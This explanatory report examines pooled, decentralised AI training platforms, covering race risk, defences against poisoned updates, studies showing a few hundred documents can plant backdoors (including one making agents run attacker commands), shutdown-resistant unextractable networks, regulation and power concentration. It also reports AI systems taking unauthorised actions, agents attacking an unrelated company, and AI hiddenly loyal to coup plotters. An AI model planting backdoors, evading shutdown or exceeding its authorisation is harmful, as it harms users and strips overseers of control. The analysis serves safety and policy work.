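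But while the largest companies continue to train their own networks, the platform adds a competitor. With no information and the same settings as before, a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. The platform reduces the number of competitors only if it replaces projects that would otherwise have competed separately. That is more plausible for a consortium of institutions like Project Tapestry than for volunteers with one graphics card each.

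A platform far behind the two leading teams might make no difference, because if all teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. A careful competitor might even help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that rivals should slow down if a company can convincingly commit to doing so itself. Gan finds a smaller benefit, with one restrained lab out of three achieving only 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

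An open platform could not easily make such a commitment, because participants who disagree can copy the network and leave. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run held a complete copy, though those in the Pluralis-8B run did not. A group that leaves keeps what the network has already learned, but it loses the other participants' future contributions and has only its own compute. Leaving would be most tempting if the final step to a much more powerful AI required a clever idea and little extra computation. Bostrom notes that openness would help small groups in that situation, since they could add the last insight to what was already published.

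Participants can also stay on the platform but keep their best discoveries to themselves, especially if they are companies or governments that compete elsewhere. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a possible bargain between rivals in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. A platform that already shares every discovery with everyone can't offer them in exchange for such an agreement.

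### Would outsiders make the network safer?

Outsiders who can study an AI system may find ways to make it safer, but also ways to make it more capable. Openness improves the balance between safety and capability only if it helps safety work more. Bostrom gives two reasons why it might. Developers can more easily deceive themselves about safety than about capability, because a system that is less capable than they think soon fails at something, while a hidden danger may not show up until an accident. Outsiders also have less to gain financially from greater capability, so they may put more of their effort into safety.

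But volunteers may prefer to work on capability because it is more enjoyable or a better way to show off their skills. Open contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun may add to this preference, since they rely on quick scores and no comparable score measures whether a powerful AI will remain under control. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many people in different places. A platform could offset this by paying for safety research and for attempts to find dangerous behaviour.

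Companies can let independent researchers examine their models and plans without publishing their code, and Bostrom favours this kind of partial openness. A platform that also published its training data and earlier versions of the network could help researchers trace when and why a dangerous tendency appeared. But competition makes companies less willing to provide access. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers.

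Another argument is that openness leads to many AI systems, which could keep one another in check if one escaped human control. Bostrom doubts this, because systems built from the same code may have the same flaw. The problem would be worse with a shared network, since everyone would use the same weights.

### Could earlier arrival be good?

Speeding up AI is not necessarily bad, even if AI is dangerous. Bostrom points out that almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, nearly 1 per cent of the people now alive would die because of a year's delay. Someone who cared only about people now alive should accept the delay if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 percentage point. Someone who gave equal weight to future generations would accept it for a much smaller reduction, because extinction would also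 prevent those generations from existing.

Advanced AI might also protect humanity from other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. In that case, delay would leave people exposed for longer. This argument against delay depends on whether AI would reduce those dangers, and on how large they are compared with the danger from AI itself.

Delay also helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. In Gan's example, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by 64 per cent. If the research achieved nothing, slowing down would make matters worse, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer before the period ended.

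For an open platform, the effect of timing alone is probably small. In the earlier example, new participants brought the frontier forward by 12 days, so about 0.03 per cent of people now alive would benefit who would otherwise have died too soon. For someone who cares only about people now alive, this gain would be worthwhile if the platform raised the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone by less than about 0.03 percentage points.

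## Can a shared network be protected from bad contributions?

Strangers who help train a network can also damage it, sometimes by accident. A machine with a hardware fault or an outdated copy of the weights may send updates that make the network worse. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, the scoring system that Covenant-72B later used. They point out that people may also send faulty updates while honestly trying to earn more. Others try to earn rewards without doing the work, by copying someone else's update or by signing up several times and submitting the same update under each name.

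Deliberate sabotage is called poisoning. A participant may contribute corrupted data, or a corrupted update trained on data that nobody else sees. Some poisoning makes the network worse at everything it does. A subtler kind plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone could also openly teach the network a harmful skill, such as breaking into computers. In that case the data may be accurate and the computation done correctly, so checks for errors and cheating would not catch the problem.

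### Limiting the influence of one update

Suppose five participants propose changes to one weight: 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and −5. The last comes from a saboteur or a broken machine.

mean = (0.09 + 0.10 + 0.11 + 0.12 − 5) ÷ 5 = −0.92

median = 0.10

If the platform takes the mean of the proposed updates, one saboteur moves the weight a long way in the wrong direction. The median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, stays close to what the honest participants proposed, and it would be the same if the saboteur had sent −5 million. Using the median is a simple form of robust aggregation, which combines updates in a way that limits the effect of outliers.

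A saboteur can still influence the median by staying within the range of the honest values, or by controlling most of the participants. The median also discards honest work by a minority. If four participants propose no change to a weight and a translator proposes a change of 0.5, the median is 0 and the translator's contribution is lost. On a platform meant for any task, many useful contributions could be outliers.

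The median would also have worked poorly for Covenant-72B. Its compression left out most entries, which counted as zero, so the median would have been zero for any weight that fewer than half of the participants had sent a value for.

Lidin and colleagues note that many of the more sophisticated methods add a lot of overhead or slow down learning. Covenant-72B instead scaled each update relative to the median update size, so nobody could dominate a round by sending a very large one. With 20 contributors, each had roughly a twentieth of the influence. But an update of normal size can still point in a harmful direction, and a saboteur can keep pushing that way for many rounds. The 2025 version also relied on honest updates being similar in size because everyone trains on similar text. They would not be if one participant were teaching the network a language and another were correcting a few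 dates.

### Scoring updates by their effect

To score an update, Gauntlet's validator applies a scaled-down version of it and calculates:

score = loss before the update − loss after it

If the loss on a sample of text falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. A strongly negative score suggests that the update is faulty or hostile. Scores vary a lot between rounds, so the validator ranks participants against one another and gives each a long-term rating, like a chess rating. When Gauntlet was first used, to train a network with 1.2 billion parameters, 15 participants contributed per round, but the validators could compare only five. They therefore accepted most updates based on the participants' earlier results.

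To detect copying, the validator records +1 if an update improves the network more on the participant's assigned text than on random text and −1 if not, and keeps a running average. Honest participants usually get +1, while a copier gets it only about half the time, so the copier's average stays near zero. The validator multiplies each participant's rating by this average, which leaves the copier with almost no score. It also cuts a participant's average by a quarter each time they fail a quick check, for example by submitting late or drifting too far from the shared weights.

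Rewards grow with the square of the score, which discourages people from registering more than once. If a person's score is proportional to their computing power, one registration with a score of 10 earns 100 shares of the reward, while splitting the same computing power across ten registrations with a score of 1 each earns only 10 shares in total.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system can miss malicious behaviour, and that a single very bad update may get through before the sender's rating falls. Backdoors are especially hard for it to detect, because a network with a backdoor can predict ordinary text as well as one without.

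### Checking the computation

A platform can also check whether participants did the calculations they claim. Prime Intellect's *TOPLOC* (2025) does this for model-generated text, such as the attempts that scattered machines produce for reinforcement learning. Each machine sends a compact fingerprint of the numbers inside the network as it generated the text. A checker runs the text through the correct model and compares the results with the fingerprint, which takes much less time than generating the text. The fingerprint is 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 32 kilobytes for a 4,000-token attempt, and the comparison allows for small rounding differences between chips.

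In tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. A participant therefore could not secretly use a smaller model. But the method does not check training updates and cannot detect whether the task itself is harmful.

*A Proof of Useful Work for Artificial Intelligence on the Blockchain* (Lihu, Du and colleagues, 2020) proposed checking training by repeating it. Verifiers receive the data and other inputs for a training step, run the step again and see whether they get the same result. Repeating every step would double the computation, so a platform would probably check a random sample. If it checks 5 per cent of steps, a participant who fakes 100 steps has a 0.6 per cent chance of going undetected (0.95¹⁰⁰), and one who fakes a single step has a 95 per cent chance. Spot checks therefore work well against free-riders, who must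 cheat often to save much work, but badly against a saboteur who needs to fake only a few steps.

Repeating a participant's training step also shows only whether they followed the instructions. If the training data contain a backdoor, a participant who does the calculation correctly will train it into the network and still pass the check. A participant who has found a better training method will fail because their result won't match.

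### Deposits and admission checks

Another option is to make cheating expensive. Lihu and colleagues propose that participants lock up digital coins before they begin. Honest participants get their coins back plus a fee, while dishonest ones lose theirs to the honest ones. Under a Microsoft proposal, *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (2019), participants build a dataset for a continually updated public model and earn money or points for data that keep the model accurate on a test set.

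A cheat who leaves a $1,000 deposit and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught loses $50 on average, which will deter someone who expects to gain less than that. The deposit may not deter a saboteur with motives outside the platform, and it might exclude an honest translator who cannot spare $1,000. The platform must also find the problem before it returns the deposit, and a backdoor could stay hidden for years.

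Agora's Authorizer tries to keep bad participants from joining. It can check that a machine is powerful enough, runs unmodified official software, is reachable by other participants and belongs to an identifiable account. It then issues a signed credential, which other machines can verify without contacting the Authorizer. Credentials expire quickly, so Pluralis can exclude a participant by refusing to renew its credential. But Avraham and colleagues concede that the operator cannot directly confirm that a machine is doing its work once it has joined. A banned participant might also return under a new identity if accounts are easy to create.

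The organisers chose the training text for Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B, which gave these models a protection that a platform for any task would lack. If anyone can supply data, the platform's operators need to know how much bad data it can tolerate.

### How few poisoned documents are enough?

Earlier research assumed that a saboteur had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger networks harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 networks with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the network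 to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked at every network size tested with 250 documents, but the researchers saw no success with 100. The largest networks had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not make them any safer. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest networks' training text, whereas 0.1 per cent would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

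This is a serious problem for open data, since one person could easily contribute 250 documents. If the number of bad documents matters more than their share, recruiting more honest contributors would not reduce the danger.

However, the experiment involved only simple backdoors and what Anthropic calls "low-stakes behaviors", and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean text did weaken a similar backdoor that made the network switch to German.

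### What later studies found

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both a more dangerous behaviour and its survival. They trained networks on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the networks into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command that would let the saboteur run programs on the user's machine. The table shows the percentage of test requests on which this happened at least once in 32 tries:

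| Parameters | More effective trigger | Less effective trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived post-training and was stronger in larger networks. The poisoned networks scored within one point of clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

A harmful command was harder to plant than gibberish. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of requests. This result is from a single run with the less effective trigger, but it suggests that some behaviours would take more than 250 documents to plant.

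Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in website comments would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of web pages. Software that extracts the text of a page kept 71.9 per cent of planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the quality filters:

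0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 per cent

At that rate, a saboteur would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the training set. On an open platform, the same person could submit the documents directly, so the platform would need strict filters of its own.

Graf and colleagues also trained networks on text that favoured one company over a rival. After fine-tuning on clean data, a network with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while networks with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The two studies measured different behaviours, and one tested mostly smaller networks than the other, so it is unclear how vulnerable frontier models are.

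Whether more clean data help depends on the kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the loss of general quality when part of the training text is corrupted. It follows roughly

damage ≈ C × (share of bad data)^a

where C and a are positive numbers that depend on the network's size and how long it has trained. Adding good data lowers the share of bad data and so reduces this damage.

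Dilution is a less reliable defence against backdoors. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports on fine-tuning models to answer one named person in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the language model Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Without any clean examples, it hardly learned the behaviour even from 100,000 poisoned ones. The clean examples may have helped by showing the model when to answer normally. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the backdoor's peak success rate was at least 42 per cent in every run, even with 400,000 clean examples.

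Filters could miss poisoned text that looks ordinary, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to restrict what the finished agent can do, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky commands. A platform can enforce such restrictions in its own products, but not on the computers of people who download the weights.

Data that never leave their owner's computer are even harder to check, because other participants cannot inspect them for errors or poisoning. Separate modules, like those of Gesmundo and Dean or FlexOlmo, can limit the harm, since a bad one leaves the others unchanged and can be removed. A poisoned module could still harm anyone who builds on it before somebody notices.

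### Who tests the finished network?

Even if every contribution is honest, the finished network may have dangerous abilities. Large AI companies usually test a new model for abilities such as helping people make biological weapons or break into computers. They also publish a report on the tests and train the model to refuse some requests. A company that judges its own product may be too lenient, especially when a delay would cost it money. But it has staff whose job is to run the tests, and managers who can postpone the release.

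The open projects of 2026 published much less about safety. Lidin and colleagues tested the chat version of Covenant-72B on 13 benchmarks covering areas such as general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, but they reported no tests of dangerous abilities or of whether the model refuses harmful requests. For Pluralis-8B, a public dashboard showed the loss, training speed and accuracy on standard benchmarks, and automatic alerts warned the operators about technical faults such as a rising loss. These measures help keep a training run working properly, but they would not reveal a dangerous ability.

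Neither network was close to the frontier, so the danger was probably small. An open project that caught up with the largest companies would need tests at least as thorough as theirs, and someone to pay for them. It would also have to search specifically for backdoors, because a test can reveal a backdoor only if it includes the trigger.

Testing is harder when a network keeps changing. The shared weights of Covenant-72B went through about 6,200 rounds of updates, far too many to run a full safety test after each one. A platform that trained continuously could test a version every few months and recommend that people use only tested versions. But if participants hold the current weights, as they did in the Covenant-72B run, they could still use an untested version.

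Someone must also decide how the network should behave. Covenant AI's own team did this for Covenant-72B by choosing the examples for the chat version and fine-tuning it after the open run ended.

A platform that accepts any task could not leave these decisions until the end, because each new task can change what the network does. Suppose a security engineer wants to teach it to find software flaws so that programmers can fix them. Criminals could use the same skill to break in. A validator can measure how well the network finds flaws, but people have to decide whether it should learn that skill. Project Tapestry plans to have people review contributions, which is manageable for a consortium but would be slow and expensive if thousands of strangers were proposing tasks.

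## Who could stop or restrict a network trained by everyone?

If people discover that a shared network is dangerous, someone has to be able to stop or restrict it. AI rules usually depend on there being a company that can. Frontier training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that are expensive, use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. An identifiable company owns each data centre, so a government knows whom to inspect and order to stop.

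Many AI rules apply only above a threshold of training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could cause large-scale harm, and places extra duties on its provider. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but developers can estimate how much they will use before training begins.

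### What pooled training changes

Kryś and colleagues expect pooled training, better algorithms and cheaper hardware to help spread AI capabilities. They think pooled training would matter most if the companies that now release open weights stopped doing so. It would then be one of the few remaining ways for outsiders to get a strong model they could use without restrictions.

Another concern is that a shared network could be hard to shut down. A government can still limit large-scale use of a downloadable model, because serving it to many people takes specialised chips that few groups can afford. A peer-to-peer network, in which participants' computers coordinate directly with each other, might train and run a model without any such point of control. If one computer failed, the others would reorganise and carry on.

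Pooled training can also weaken compute thresholds, because the chips no longer have to be in one place or belong to one company. Compute governance specialists Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think the danger is overstated. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, a 2025 news article in Transformer, they point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. The article adds that reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder, because it needs less communication between chips.

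An open platform has to advertise for participants, so it is a poor way to train in secret. Anyone could watch the Pluralis-8B run on a public dashboard. A regulator would probably find a large open run easily but might not find anyone who could stop it.

Low-communication training lets the chips be spread across different locations, but a run still needs at least as many of them as conventional training does. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful.

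### Three powers over a network

A company that trains its own model can halt training, withhold the weights and stop people from using the finished model. Anthropic used all three powers in 2026. It halted some training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In November it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

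The Next Web reports that Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June, after the White House barred foreign nationals from using them. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign-born employees, and came after someone published a way around Fable 5's safety controls.

An open platform may lack some of these powers, depending on its design:

| Design | Halt training | Withhold the weights | Stop use |
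|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable model | Only before release | Only before release | No, except by limiting access to large numbers of chips |
| Network with a central operator | Yes, unless participants hold full copies | Yes, unless participants hold full copies | Yes, unless participants hold full copies |
| Unextractable network with no operator | Only if enough participants leave | Largely | Only if enough participants leave |

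Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to ensure that the release of an unsafe frontier model is "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A company can reverse a release if the model runs only on its own computers. Once people have downloaded the weights, however, the company cannot recall them, and people can keep running the model and train it further.

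A central operator cannot stop participants from using a network if they hold all of it. Covenant AI could have stopped merging updates to Covenant-72B, but every participant already had a full copy. In the Pluralis-8B run, participants held only parts of the network, and Pluralis's own machines ran the first and last stages. The company could have ended the run by switching those machines off.

### How an unextractable network works

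Pluralis wants to go further and build networks that no participant can ever copy, mainly for financial reasons. Its paper *A Third Path* argues that people will pay to train an open model only if the model can earn money. Participants would own shares in proportion to the training they contributed, and users would pay for access. If anyone could copy the weights, a competitor could run the same model more cheaply in one data centre, and the shares would be worth little.

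Splitting the network among participants is not enough to stop someone from copying all of it, because a participant could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every part. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the parts continually so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together.

Suppose one stage of the network ends with a matrix of weights V, and the next begins with a matrix U. The first stage picks a random invertible matrix T and sends it to the second. They then change their weights:

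V becomes V × T

U becomes T⁻¹ × U

The changes cancel out, because (V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U) = V × U, so the network produces the same outputs as before. Both stages then delete T.

As an example with single numbers in place of the matrices, if V is 6 and U is 2, together they multiply their input by 12. A change with T = 3 makes V 18 and U 2/3. Another with T = 1/2 makes V 9 and U 4/3. The product is still 12 after each change. But someone who copied the first stage after one change and the second stage after both would have 18 and 4/3, which multiply to 24.

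A thief could easily guess a single missing number, but in Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models tested, T has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million numbers. Newcomers must also wait for two changes before they join, so that nobody can leave one stage and enter the next in time to link the two versions. With a change every 30 seconds, the wait is a minute.

With the method, two small language models predicted text as well after 10,000 changes as before, though running them took about 3 per cent longer and 10 per cent more graphics memory. When the researchers assembled a network from mismatched parts, it initially predicted text about as badly as an untrained one. Repairing it took at least 60 per cent of the compute needed to train an equally good network from scratch.

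That would stop a volunteer with one graphics card, but a large company could see it as a 40 per cent saving. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, and they tested the method only in simulations on a single machine. Hiding the weights also doesn't prevent someone from training a rival model on the network's answers.

### Easier to withhold, harder to switch off

People who download a model can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) argues that an unextractable network would make this harder because participants would have to approve changes collectively, so one person could not quietly create a dangerous version. This is an advantage over open weights as long as the participants are willing to refuse harmful changes.

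The same design could make shutdown much harder. Long, the founder of Pluralis, calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of the approach. A company can cut the power to its data centres, but a network without an operator keeps running as long as the remaining machines together hold all its parts. If the network pays participants, they have a reason to stay, and newcomers have a reason to replace those who leave.

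Long writes that everyone would have to withdraw at about the same time. That is slightly too strong, since the network also fails if a single stage loses all its machines. Suppose it has seven stages with 15 machines each, roughly like Pluralis-8B, and each machine has an 80 per cent chance of leaving. The probability that every stage keeps at least one machine is:

(1 − 0.8¹⁵)⁷ ≈ 78 per cent

If each machine has a 95 per cent chance of leaving, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. The network would run slowly with so few machines, but it could recover if others joined. So the network might continue even if a large majority decided to stop.

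Long's worst case, which was speculative in 2024, is a network that can influence people and keeps recruiting more computers. By September 2026, Amodei was warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly controlled AI agents might be able to take over computers across the internet. Such a swarm would not need volunteers, but both it and a network running on volunteers' computers would be hard to switch off because they would be spread across thousands of machines with different owners.

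Long suggests that outsiders could halt a dangerous training run in an emergency by flooding it with bad updates. This becomes less likely to work as platforms get better at protecting themselves against sabotage by rejecting such updates. It also would not stop a finished network that people were already using.

Long nevertheless expects shared networks to reduce risk overall, partly because their design and training data would be public. He claims this would remove the danger of hidden harmful behaviour. But a few hundred poisoned documents are hard to find among millions, even when everyone can read them. In their later paper, Long and colleagues also concede that nobody could inspect or disable the weights of an unextractable network, which could help people run harmful services "without fear of takedown". They suggest that participants jointly monitor the model and publish the results.

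Even if nobody could extract a network's weights, a company that controlled admission, as in Agora, could end the run by refusing to renew anyone's credentials. But participants would have to trust that company with their investment, and much of the point of Pluralis's design is to remove the need for such trust.

### How much danger would pooled training add?

The usual way to judge an open model is by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do without it. Suppose the best downloadable model finds 60 of 100 known software flaws. A pooled network that finds 40 would give an attacker little new, even though finding flaws is dangerous, while one that finds 75 would give the attacker 15 more.

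By this standard, the pooled networks of 2026 added almost no danger. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. Covenant-72B trailed by two or three years, if Clark's comparison is right. Someone looking for a model to misuse could download a more capable open-weight one from a company.

Companies might stop releasing open weights. If they did, a pooled project that trained from scratch would still need a couple of years to match the last models they had released, but a project that started from one of those models could improve on it immediately. In that second case, the added risk would come from whatever participants taught the model.

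Participants could also pool their chips to run a model. Kryś and colleagues find open weights less worrying because running a model at scale is expensive, but that argument would be weaker if thousands of people shared the cost. However, Mozilla found that a model small enough for one server scored only ten points below the best on a widely used index of ability, so people who want to run a strong model privately can often do so already.

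A network with no operator and weights that nobody can extract could add danger even if it were no more capable than a downloadable model, because it could offer a large public service that nobody could shut down. Comparing benchmark scores is therefore not enough to judge the added danger of this design.

Judging releases by marginal risk can also let the total danger keep growing, because each model can look acceptable if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. A pooled project that always stayed just behind the best open-weight model would never seem to add much risk, but it would make open-weight models harder for governments to restrict later.

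### Who would be legally responsible?

The AI Act places its duties on the provider, roughly the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Giving the model away does not change this. Under the European Commission's guidelines, when a consortium has a model developed, the provider is usually its coordinator, but may be the consortium itself. Covenant AI would therefore probably be the provider of Covenant-72B, and the AI Alliance or a new governing body would be the provider of Tapestry's model.

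The guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B exceeded that threshold, but its training took only about a twentieth of the compute at which the strictest duties begin. Pluralis-8B was below both thresholds.

SB 53 applies to a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, based on the compute that person has used or intends to use. An organiser who starts a very large run might qualify, but a participant who supplies a thousandth of the compute probably would not. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a volunteer project is unlikely to earn that much.

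Neither definition fits a network without a coordinator. Regulators might pursue the people who wrote its software, the website that offers access to it or the participants who run the network, but none of them controls all of it. Regulators would have an easier case against a company that built a product on the network, because the AI Act separately regulates providers of AI systems.

Even when a network has a known developer, the law may not require that developer to report a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Act might not require a report of such an incident, because "property" in the Act's definition of serious harm seems to mean physical objects. The Commission has recognised that the definition suits AI products better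 than frontier models.

### Would the 2026 proposals reach open platforms?

In July 2026, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, and more than 1,200 people signed the statement, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted by Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, names the open-source community as a partner in that work but does not explain how anyone would slow down a project that has no management.

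Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for a law. Parekh explains that they would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Each measure would work differently on an open platform:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. An open platform could do this if it had someone to write the assessment.
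- Government or licensed testers could block a release or even internal training. They could give such an order to a central operator, but it would have little effect on people who already held the weights.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company. A public run needs them less, since anyone may already watch it, but an unextractable network would hide the weights from them too.
- Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Participants with their own copies could ignore the delay.
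- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety. Someone would have to measure the shared network and be able to stop it.

Such rules could miss an open platform completely. For example, the rules in Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Even if a pooled run passed the compute threshold, there might be no company that met the financial one.

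The exemption is partly deliberate. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also wants to replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds over time, because dangerous models will probably take less compute to train. A capability threshold would be more likely to cover a pooled project, unless the financial condition still excluded it.

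Some critics want the companies to stop altogether. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, ridicules the 14-day version of the waiting period that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. An obvious objection to a full stop is that open platforms would simply overtake the companies. In pre-training, this would take a while. If the frontier stood still and pooled projects began with 5,000 times less compute, they would need:

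ln(5,000) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 2.8 years

That assumes the 20-fold yearly growth Epoch AI projected. At the fivefold yearly growth of recent runs, they would need 5.3 years. A stop of a year or two could therefore work without covering pre-training on open platforms. Its designers would have to consider pooled post-training sooner, because that can start from an open-weight model only months behind the frontier.

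In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Gold (2026) proposes requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, though not of those they use only internally. This is almost the opposite of a licence. Gold argues that it would slow development, and it might, because companies would earn less from models that anyone could copy. But no company could withdraw a model after release, and companies might keep their best models to themselves.

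### The case for leaving open platforms free

The best argument for leaving these platforms alone is that restrictions would currently prevent very little harm. Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. It would be odd to restrict Covenant-72B while leaving much more capable models available.

Restrictions would also do harm, particularly to projects that rely on private data or serve small communities. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A project like that might not survive if it needed a licence and a team of lawyers.

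Central control can also lead to mistaken restrictions. Anthropic said the method that prompted the June order revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, yet customers everywhere lost access to both models. Users of a network that no government can switch off would keep their access whether an order was mistaken or justified.

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and society can develop adequate defences. To check this, regulators could regularly compare the best pooled network with the best downloadable model. They would need to agree in advance on what to do if the pooled network pulled ahead, because a rule made after participants had copied the weights could restrict only future versions.

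The argument for leaving projects unrestricted is weakest for an unextractable network with no operator. A government can wait to see how most projects develop because it can still act against the organiser later. It may not be able to do that with a network built to run without an organiser, so it should ask for an off switch before the network becomes valuable to the people who run it.

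## Does an open platform spread power or concentrate it?

Whoever can switch off a shared network or choose which updates enter it has power. Supporters of open platforms hope to take these powers away from a few large companies, but may only transfer them to a new set of organisers.

### The case that it spreads power

LeCun complains that most people download AI models while few make the decisions that shape them. The AI Alliance says much the same in its launch statement for Project Tapestry, noting that even when a company releases a model's weights, it has usually already chosen the training data, objectives, design and tests. An open platform addresses this complaint only if participants help make those choices. The strangers who lent machines to the Covenant-72B training run did not, so they had little more influence on the model than the people who later downloaded it.

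Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who founded the blockchain marketplace SingularityNET, has long argued that many builders should develop advanced AI, so that no single company or government controls it. This argument holds only if the builders can act independently. If thousands of people contribute through one company's merging software, that company is still the only independent builder.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that ordinary people have bargaining power because leaders need citizens for an economy and an army. Drago and Laine (2025) warn in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* that AI able to do all human work would end this dependence. Drago counts open-source AI among the remedies, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*.

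People keep leverage over a platform only while it needs something they can withhold. A hospital that contributes a separate module can threaten to withdraw it. A translator whose examples have already changed the shared weights can withhold only future examples, which gives the translator little leverage once the network translates well.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Forethought, which published the report, thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects. Human soldiers and officials can refuse to join a coup, but AI systems doing their jobs might be loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly. The plotters might also have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, weapons development and hacking.

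Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders. An open platform could help with this only if its network were close to the frontier, since a model two or three years behind would be a poor defence against the newest one. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This is an argument against relying on one shared network, because a single hidden loyalty could affect a country's army, police and courts if all three used the same weights.

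### Why it could concentrate power instead

A successful shared network could leave no rival worth using. If two platforms have 600 and 400 equally skilled participants, the larger one improves faster, so newcomers choose it and members of the smaller one gradually switch. These choices are sensible for each participant, but they soon leave everyone without an alternative.

The AI Alliance wants Tapestry's model to outperform all others and expects the consortium's access to data to give it a "structural advantage". A company seeking a monopoly might have the same aims. The Alliance also wants members to build many different models on the shared base, but those models would all depend on it for improvements. Specialised rivals might survive, because participants gain less from one another when their tasks are unrelated.

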